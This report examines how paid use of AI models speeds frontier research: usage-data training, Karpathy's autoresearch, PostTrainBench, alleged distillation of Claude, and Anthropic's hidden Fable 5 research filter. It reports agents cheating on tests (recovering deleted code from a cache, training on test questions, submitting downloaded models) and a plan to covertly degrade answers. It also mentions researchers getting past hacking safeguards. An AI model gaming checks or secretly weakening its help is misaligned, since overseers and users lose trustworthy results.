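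Cursor makes one kind of training task by giving an agent a working program with a large set of tests and having it delete a feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and it earns a reward if the tests pass. No user has to wait for an answer or judge one. Cursor can also choose how difficult these tasks are, whereas customers mostly bring whatever problems they have, many of which a strong model can already solve.

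Synthetic tasks don't prevent cheating. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Both tricks passed the tests, but Cursor found them with monitoring agents. In live use, a customer might have been happy with the result.

Users' reactions should have a clearer advantage for teaching style, such as how much an agent explains, though Cursor has found another way to teach some of this. When Composer 2.5 made a mistake partway through a long task, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point and saw how it changed the model's behaviour. It then trained the model to behave that way without the hint. A user's reaction to the finished task would have given much less information about which of several hundred steps went wrong.

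Paid experts are a third source of training data. They can explain what is wrong with an answer and work on problems that few customers would bring, but they are expensive and slow. If just 1% of Tab's 400 million daily requests led someone to accept or reject a suggestion, Cursor would get four million judgements a day. At ten seconds each, paid reviewers would need about 11,000 hours to match that, which is a day's work for nearly 1,400 people. They would also have to guess what somebody else wanted, which would make their judgements worse in that respect.

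A few experts can still judge a model better than many users can. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o that the A/B test did not detect. The best use of paid experts may therefore be to check what a model has learned from its users.

Extra users also bring diminishing returns. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a company needs four times as many reactions to halve it. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's reward signal is noisy and needs large batches, which puts small developers at a disadvantage. But a company that already has hundreds of millions of users probably gains little from the next hundred million, except in rare languages and unusual kinds of work. The data benefit therefore depends mostly on whether a developer has a popular product at all, whereas in the revenue channel a company with twice the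 sales can buy roughly twice the chips.

### From coding products to AI research

Training on usage data speeds up AI progress only if it improves frontier models or makes models better at research. Much of AI research is programming, so an agent that writes more reliable code for customers should also write more reliable code for experiments. Most of the improvements Cursor has measured are of this kind.

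Users' reactions are less likely to teach a model which experiment to run. In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A researcher may need weeks to find out that an idea was bad, and by then nobody will connect the failure to a particular suggestion. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. That would help more with engineering projects that have a clear outcome than with research in which most reasonable ideas fail.

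The data may also contain little AI research. Data from researchers at companies with business contracts is mostly excluded from training, and frontier developers have strong reasons to keep their work from rivals. Academics and hobbyists contribute data, but they rarely work at the scale of a frontier company.

Grok 4.5 is the best example of a coding model speeding up the development of its successor. SpaceXAI and Cursor needed training problems that even frontier models failed to solve. Engineers specified each problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the training environments. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. We can't infer from this how much sooner Grok 4.5 was ready, because the claim covers only some of the environments. But if users' reactions had improved those agents,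 then Cursor's customers indirectly contributed to AI research.

An internal-use limit would block the last step of this path, where the developer's own agents build the training environments. SpaceX could still train Grok on its customers' reactions, and the product would keep improving. But it would have to employ people to build the next set of environments, or pay for another company's coding agents if that company's terms allowed it.

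## Autoresearch: AI experiments run by outsiders with released models

Anyone who pays for a coding agent can have it do AI research, as long as the seller's terms allow it. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then working independently, published a small program that makes this easy. It needs one graphics chip (GPU) and an agent such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex. A limit on internal use would not affect this kind of research, so any help the research gives the frontier is leakage.

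### A hundred experiments a night

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) gives the agent a single file of code that defines and trains a small language model. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It edits the code, for example by changing the model's structure or the size of the training steps.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text from outside the training data.
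4. It keeps the edit if the predictions improved, and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

The person writes only the instructions. At 12 experiments an hour, they can go to bed and wake up to about 100 results.

The score is the validation loss, in bits per byte:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it, and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Better predictions give the actual tokens higher probabilities, which lowers the loss. Because every experiment lasts five minutes, an edit that slows training has to improve learning enough to make up for it. But the agent finds the best model only for one particular chip and a very short run.

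VentureBeat reports that 126 experiments in one night lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of nearly 3%. Karpathy then had an agent work for two days on a 12-layer model from *nanochat*, his program for training small chatbots cheaply. The agent tried about 700 changes. According to the newsletter Latent Space, about 20 helped and also worked on a 24-layer model. They included adjustments to the initial weights, the attention mechanism and the settings of the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights at each training step.

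The larger model was a good test of the agent's changes because the agent had not tuned them on it. *nanochat* makes models wider as they get deeper, so doubling the number of layers makes the main part of the network about eight times as large. The changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. In a comment on Hacker News (2026), Karpathy described a second round that cut the time to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a public project where people compete to train a small model quickly. This time the agent also wrote new architecture code, some of which helped.

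The leaderboard in *nanochat* records what people had achieved in the weeks before:

| Change | Hours to match GPT-2 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | |
| Larger model, lower numerical precision | 2.91 | 4% |
| More text per training step | 2.76 | 5% |
| New dataset from Nvidia | 2.02 | 27% |
| Autoresearch, round one | 1.80 | 11% |
| Autoresearch, round two | 1.65 | 8% |

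Each round of autoresearch saved more time than either of the early February changes, but much less than switching to a better dataset, which an agent allowed to edit only the training code can't do.

The research took two days on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $1,150 at the prices quoted in *nanochat*. The first round saves about $5 each time somebody trains the small model, but an 11% saving on a $100 million training run would be worth $11 million.

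The two rounds together made training 22% faster. If frontier algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 22% gain equals about ten weeks of progress. That is an upper bound, because it assumes that the changes work just as well on huge models and that frontier companies didn't already use them. The companies probably already used many of the changes, since the second round borrowed from a public project.

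### Where the agents get stuck

Autoresearch discards any edit that doesn't help immediately, even one that would have helped after two more edits, so it tends to stop finding improvements.

*AutoScientists* (2026) compared autoresearch's single agent with a team of agents on the same code. Starting from a loss of 0.998, the team took 34 experiments to reach about 0.978, and the single agent took 65. Both then started from an already improved version, with the same list of known dead ends. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The team's first discovery was a change to the order of operations in the attention mechanism, which the single agent had never tried. More computing power alone would probably not have helped the single agent much, because it was short of ideas.

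The company Prime Intellect saw the same problem when it collected about 10,000 runs of agents competing in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that Karpathy's agent had borrowed from. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Opus kept stopping, while Codex could spend hours on the same few settings.

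*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed image classifiers. In its last phase it tested 18 hypotheses and accepted two, which raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The researchers stopped there because they decided the gain didn't justify another week of H100 time.

The speedrun also allows a comparison between AI agents and people. METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. Two of those improved kernels, the low-level code that carries out calculations on a chip. Another agent found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human had noticed.

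METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none relied on a newly invented idea. But most recent human records were similar, so four cases are too few to show that agents are less original. METR also couldn't tell how much the human partners had contributed or how many attempts had failed. Still, shallow and moderate contributions, mostly by people, together account for about 21-fold of the contest's 31-fold speed-up.

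### PostTrainBench

Autoresearch works on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do post-training on their own. Each agent received a small base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It had to find its own training data on the internet and write its own code. There were 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests, which ranged from mathematics to health advice.

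In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It started a training job that would have taken almost 15 hours and stopped it after nearly six. It then switched to a tenth of the data, fixed a missing file and trained the model twice more. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and the agent cost $4.62 to run, not counting the GPU.

The best agent in the March paper averaged 23.2%. The human comparison was the official assistant versions of the same models, which averaged 51.1%. Clark gives later scores, including one for Locus, the system that Intology built on Claude Opus 5:

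| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained base models | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Intology's Locus | 44.7% |
| Official versions by human teams | 51.1% |

Intology raised Opus 5's score by more than ten points without changing the model. Outsiders can therefore get more research ability out of a released model than its developer's standard tools do.

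The human teams had thousands of GPU hours, but they were building general assistants, while each agent was training a model for a single test. Agents sometimes beat the official versions on narrow tasks. One trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. Some of the early gains may have come from teaching the models the right answer format more than new skills, since the base models scored 18.1% without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples.

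Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished assistant and submitting it as their own work. When an AI judge caught an agent cheating, Rank and colleagues gave its run the base model's score. Human researchers who use such agents have to check for the same tricks.

Intology's version of the test, PostTrainBench+, drops the ten-hour limit. Locus scored 51.6% on it using over 4,000 hours of H100 time. Clark reports that the models Locus trained surpassed the official release of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four. The comparison seems to cover only that model, so it doesn't show that agents outperform people on the main test. At $3 an hour, the computing cost about $12,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

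More time doesn't always help. msr-spare's *msr-agentic-ptb-opus-max* documents a 100-hour run in which Claude Opus 5 used three GPUs to turn a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model into a programming agent. It trained the model and also wrote a plugin, which fixed a problem with the working directory and added a short set of instructions. These are the shares of 250 software problems that each combination solved:

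| | Standard software | With the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| After training | 13.2% | 20.8% |

Opus submitted the trained model with the plugin, although the untrained model with the plugin was better. The plugin, a few lines of ordinary engineering, had helped more than four days of training. The agent acknowledged this in its final write-up, but anyone who saw only the rise from 4.4% to 20.8% would have credited the training.

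### Academic work on training and chip code

Academics have also used a released model to produce a better AI researcher. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, most of them at Chinese universities, started with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They collected 350 complete records of agents training other models and kept only successful ones. Each run had to close more than half of the gap between the base model and its official assistant version:

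$$\frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{official}} - s_{\text{base}}} > 0.5$$

where each $s$ is a test score. A successful run can still contain bad decisions, so they had GLM-5.3 grade every decision three times, on its reasoning, the choice itself and how well the agent carried it out. They then trained GLM-5.3 to imitate the good decisions, while leaving the bad ones visible as context.

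On a later version of PostTrainBench, the original GLM-5.3 scored 36.56. Training it to imitate whole records of successful research raised the score to 45.61, which was most of the gain, and leaving out the bad decisions raised it to 48.24. The tests covered six tasks, and it is unclear how much the new model would help with research whose results can't be scored quickly.

A released model helped create a version of itself that is better at training models, which is a complete recursive loop outside the frontier companies. Any developer can now read how the loop works. But a frontier company has far more records of agents doing this kind of work, because its own researchers use agents every day.

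Chip code may suit outsiders particularly well. *Infrathon* (2026) tested six models on 25 tasks to speed up the software that AI runs on. For single operations, such as one step of a model's calculations, the best of four short attempts did slightly better than one long attempt with the same total GPU time. People with a few chips can therefore make many short attempts and keep the fastest code. Long attempts worked better for larger modules and whole systems, which matter more to a company that runs thousands of chips together.

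A faster kernel should also transfer more reliably than a new training setting. It does the same calculation in less time, so its benefit doesn't depend on how a large model learns. However, the speedup does depend on the chip and the size of the calculation, and a frontier company may use different chips or calculation sizes.

### METR's trials with software developers

These results show what agents can do, but not how much time they save their users. METR tested that in early 2025 with a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

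METR began a larger trial that August and reported in February 2026 that the slowdown had probably gone. Ten developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably left out the tasks where AI helped most, and METR decided to redesign it.

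The agents of late 2026 are far more capable, so these numbers are weak evidence of how much agents help now. But the first group misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. These include outsiders' claims that agents have transformed their research and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported.

The trials also measured a way of working that differs from autoresearch. A developer who waits for an agent and then checks its code can easily lose time, while someone who starts 100 experiments before going to sleep loses almost none, even if 97 fail.

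### From a small model to the frontier

Muon, an optimizer, is the best evidence that outside work can reach the frontier. Keller Jordan, who started the speedrun, and his collaborators introduced it in the speedrun's third record, on a model with 124 million parameters. METR notes that it was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two open-weight models thousands of times as large. Jordan soon joined OpenAI. People invented Muon without an AI agent, but an agent's discovery could spread in the same way.

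Because outsiders publish their results openly, companies don't have to pay for the hundreds of changes that failed, and can test a short list of those that worked. They can also test them together, which matters because the 20 changes from Karpathy's first round saved an average of only 0.6% each. If enough outsiders try different things, a few good ideas a year could be worth a lot to a company that trains on a very large scale.

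However, outsiders work on a tiny scale. The *nanochat* model takes about $4 \times 10^{19}$ calculations to train, while Epoch AI has estimated about $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4. That is 500,000 times as many, and newer models use even more. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations that help more as models grow. Small experiments tend to understate the benefit of such innovations. They can also overstate the benefit of a trick that speeds up the first five minutes of training but doesn't help during the following three months.

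How much computation matters depends on the kind of research. In the pretraining part of *Singularity-Bench* (2026), the five agents whose runs did the most useful computation produced the five best models. Good choices still helped. Claude Opus 5.5 used nearly the same amount of computation as Opus 5 but beat it by training a smaller model on 30% more text.

Post-training seems to depend less on computing power. *RSI Arena* (2026) allowed each of ten agents 1,000 GPU-hours and found almost no correlation between the hours they used and how much their models improved on 12 tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred the model it trained to those of two agents that used about 1,000. The agents differ in skill, so extra hours might still help any one of them. But the results suggest that an outsider with a good agent can do respectable post-training research without a data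 centre, at least on small models.

So far, small projects seem to have learned more from the wider field than it has learned from them. By METR's count, techniques that contestants imported unchanged made the speedrun's training 6.7 times as fast, and techniques they adapted from elsewhere made it a further 3 times as fast. Ideas invented in the contest sped it up by a factor of only 1.6 over 22 months. Those inventions are the most likely to be new to a frontier company, and none of the four records that credit an agent introduced one.

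The companies can also run the same loop themselves. Karpathy wrote that "all LLM frontier labs will do this" (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI's researchers were already using agents heavily by August. If an outsider finds a better optimizer setting today, a frontier company's agents would probably have found it within weeks. Outside research with released models therefore seems to speed up frontier progress only a little at present, and surely less than customers' payments do.

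Outsiders' autoresearch would add more under an internal-use limit. The companies' own agents would no longer make the same discoveries first, so published discoveries would be more likely to be new to the companies. Their human researchers could still read the results and test the most promising on full-size models, using chips that the outsiders don't have.

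## Open models trained on the outputs of released models

Outsiders can also use a released model to train one of their own. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) to imitate another model's (the teacher's) answers to many questions. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run. But anyone who can send a model questions can collect its answers, so a company that sells access to its best model also gives rivals a way to copy some of the model's abilities.

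### A thousand examples and 26 minutes of training

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how cheap distillation can be. Their teacher was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. They sent it 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, through Google's API and saved its reasoning and answers. They then removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two ordinary open-weight models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions that had taken the teacher a lot of reasoning.

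The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It learned to predict the teacher's reasoning and answers one token at a time, which lowers the same kind of loss that autoresearch measures. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost around $20 at $3 per GPU-hour.

The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems:

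| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 8 |
| Student after training | 15 |
| Student after training, made to reason for longer | 17 |
| Teacher | 18 |

Muennighoff and colleagues made the student reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the link between longer reasoning and higher scores came mainly from cutting answers short, and that it also appeared in models without distillation. The rise from 8 to 15 is therefore the better measure of the effect of distillation.

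Only 54% of the teacher's 1,000 solutions were correct, so the student seems to have learned a way of working through problems more than a set of facts. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that it had already learned to reason during pretraining and that the examples only activated this ability. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and did about as well as training on the 1,000. Distillation was cheap here because Alibaba had already paid for the student's pretraining.

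*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) went much further, with 1.2 million examples and more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose them. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from its own R1. Removing wrong answers again made little difference. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, another open-weight model from Alibaba, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. Because QwQ's weights were public, nobody could have cut off access to it the way a company can cut off access to its API.

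In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as s1. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

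Anthropic released Fable 5 around 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have begun pretraining such a large model well before Fable 5 came out. Unlike with s1, no one has published a comparison of K3's scores with and without the teacher's data, so we can't tell how much the data helped.

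### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using resellers and fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers anyway. In June, the company told US senators that Alibaba had done the same on a larger scale, with nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it was describing further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). These are some of the volumes it alleged:

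| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before late February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | before late February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | before late February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

The companies allegedly wanted mainly Claude's reasoning, but also its coding and tool use. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. This could improve a student model more than imitation would, because the student learns from its own attempts and a good grader may recognise an answer it could not have written.

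Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept them for training. If so, they collected a frontier model's answers to real users' questions, which combines distillation with usage data. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help with its AI research, including work on training environments and model architecture.

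New releases can reach rivals quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* by the time it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

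Anthropic has an interest in how people read these numbers. It supports limits on chip sales to China and argues that Chinese progress is not evidence against those limits, because much of that progress depends on copying. It was also asking Washington for help because, as *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes, American export controls don't cover distillation. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the accusations.

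The American agencies support the general charge, and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They also say that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. But their advisory is unreliable on which model taught which. It lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1 first came out. (The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.)

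Several Chinese companies likely trained on Claude's answers on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much they gained. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are about 150,000 times the number of examples in s1, but s1 did about as well with 1,000 examples as with 59,000. Larger models and harder skills probably need more data than s1 did, though the returns must diminish at some point.

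### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days since a proprietary model on public sale first reached the best open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

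| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader, in December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the American open-weight leader, in December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | average on its capabilities index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |

Epoch AI's average corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. That length has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5}$, or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages about 7-hour tasks.

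The gap may be wider than these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune models to public tests, and training on distilled answers to similar questions may have the same effect. Raschka also points out that leading companies may reach a given score privately before releasing a model. Their researchers can use those unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the ones that drive the direct loop.

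The lag shows no clear trend. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The volume of distillation that Anthropic alleges grew more than tenfold in 2026. Distillation could still be helping even if the lag doesn't shrink, because if the leader's pace doubles, a follower has to double its pace to stay three months behind.

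### What copying adds to the frontier

A student model that trails its teacher doesn't advance the frontier, even if it costs little to train. In principle, a student could learn mathematics from one teacher and coding from another and become better overall than either. The persistent lag suggests that this hasn't happened yet with the best models. Copying can still speed up frontier progress indirectly, by strengthening other people's research and putting pressure on the leading developer.

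An open-weight model gives researchers much more than API access does, because they can inspect its internal calculations, change its structure and continue its training. The researchers who trained GLM-5.3 to be better at AI research needed its weights. Better open models make outside research more relevant to the frontier, because a method that works on a model three months behind the frontier is more likely to work on a frontier model than a method tested on a tiny network. Some open-model developers also have enough computing power to try new methods at full scale, as Moonshot did with the Muon optimizer.

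Open models put pressure on the leading company partly through their lower prices. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. SemiAnalysis wrote in August that open models could now do many of the same coding and agent tasks, which threatens the frontier companies' margins. A leader can respond by releasing a better model sooner. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep getting better at more valuable tasks, for which many customers will pay extra.

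But competition also reduces the money available for research. If open models can do a job after three or four months, the leader can charge a high price for it for only roughly that long. The pressure probably speeds up the leader while investors make up for the lost income, but could slow it down if they stop.

Distillation also gives companies a reason to release less. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. A company that keeps its best model in-house protects it from copying and can still use it for research, so fear of distillation could shift progress from the indirect loops to the direct one. A limit on internal use would remove much of the benefit of holding a model back.

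Followers would matter more under a limit that covered only today's leaders. Suppose the limit cut Anthropic's pace from 2 times its earlier level to 1.15 times, while a company three months behind kept advancing at 2 times. The three-month gap equals six months of progress at the earlier pace. It would shrink by 0.85 months of that progress each month, so the follower would catch up in about seven months. It would probably take longer, because the follower would have fewer new abilities to copy. Once it caught up, its own research would set the pace of the frontier, and the limit on Anthropic would have little further effect.

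### Why nobody can withdraw released weights

A developer that sells access through an API keeps the model on computers it controls, so it can see what customers ask, refuse requests, close accounts and take the model offline. Anthropic could detect the alleged campaigns and ban accounts because every request passed through its systems.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't see what they do with them, so a licence that forbids some uses is hard to enforce. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the developer later regrets the release, it can't delete other people's copies.

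Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Renting those would cost about $105 an hour, too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a company or a university. A government could require cloud providers to watch for such use, but this would miss people who own their chips.

Open release also has a disadvantage for the developer, who gets no feedback from people who run the model on their own machines. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain an advantage in some kinds of work by training directly on users' feedback.

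Distillation weakens the control that an API provides. Anthropic can withdraw Claude, but it cannot take back answers that other companies have already collected. Companies therefore try to make their models' answers less useful for training. Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning, and the American agencies recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. These measures may slow copying, but developers can also train on the outputs of an open-weight model, as Guha and colleagues did.

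A limit on AI research that came into force today would therefore leave outsiders with at least Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as capable as the best model on sale in early September. A ban on new open-weight releases would stop that minimum from rising, at least in the countries that adopted it. Mozilla reports that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Each month without a ban adds more open models that a later rule could not recall.

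## Claude Fable 5: restricting customers' AI research

A company that sells access to a model through an API can refuse to help with particular kinds of work. Anthropic applied this kind of restriction to AI research when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its own staff could still use the underlying model for research, so the restriction was roughly the reverse of a limit on internal use.

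### A hidden safeguard and a quick reversal

Fable 5 came out on 9 June with new filters for four subjects: hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier language models. When one of the first three flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic originally wrote in the system card, its 319-page safety document for the model, that Fable 5 would still answer requests flagged by the fourth filter, but less effectively and without the user knowing. Willison (2026) quoted this wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

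Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: changing the prompt before the model received it, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or switching on a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, according to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026).

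The restricted work included the software that runs pretraining, systems for spreading a training run over many chips, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's stated reason was the pace of AI development. It worried about speeding up developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a filter would also hinder the people most willing to ignore the terms.

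Protests began within hours. Late the next evening, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and API customers would get a refusal that gave the reason. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

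Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline just after the new version started. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, after Amazon researchers got past the model's hacking safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Secrecy

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible filter, as it did for hacking and biology. He thought the difference suggested that the company was protecting its market position. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Ball thought the policy strengthened the argument that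 AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies.

Critics also worried about academic benchmarking and public-interest research. Researchers who compare AI agents on research tasks need to know which model did the work. If Fable 5 failed to speed up a training run, they couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill or Anthropic had weakened it. Safety researchers would have had the same problem, because many train or modify models to study them.

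A visible filter mostly solves this. For example, Anthropic discloses in the benchmark notes on its *Claude Opus 5.5* page that another model completed the flagged tasks in frontier development, and that this probably lowered the scores.

Anthropic's system card treats it as a risk that a misaligned Claude could undermine research at other AI developers. The secret version of the safeguard would also have done something similar, by deliberately making Claude's help with that research worse.

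Anthropic defended hiding the safeguard in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower and would flag fewer harmless requests by mistake.

The reasoning for secrecy, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, is that a visible filter has to cover many more requests, because someone who sees a notice can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. He still thought the secrecy was a serious mistake. He argued that making users worry about sabotage on 3% of queries is worse than openly sending 0.3% of queries to a weaker model.

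The reversal satisfied some critics. According to Mowshowitz, Ball thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing and that its remaining filters were crude but basically necessary. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

### Anthropic's own use of the model

Making the filter visible did not answer the complaint that Anthropic was still allowing itself AI research uses that it denied to others. Jeremy Howard said the company was using the best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Will Brown of Prime Intellect told reporters it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows scientific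 progress.

According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic replied that bans on building competing models are standard in the industry and that the restriction doesn't affect most coding and machine learning work. It also said that America and its allies lead in chips and the software that runs them, and that it didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for instance by optimising their chips.

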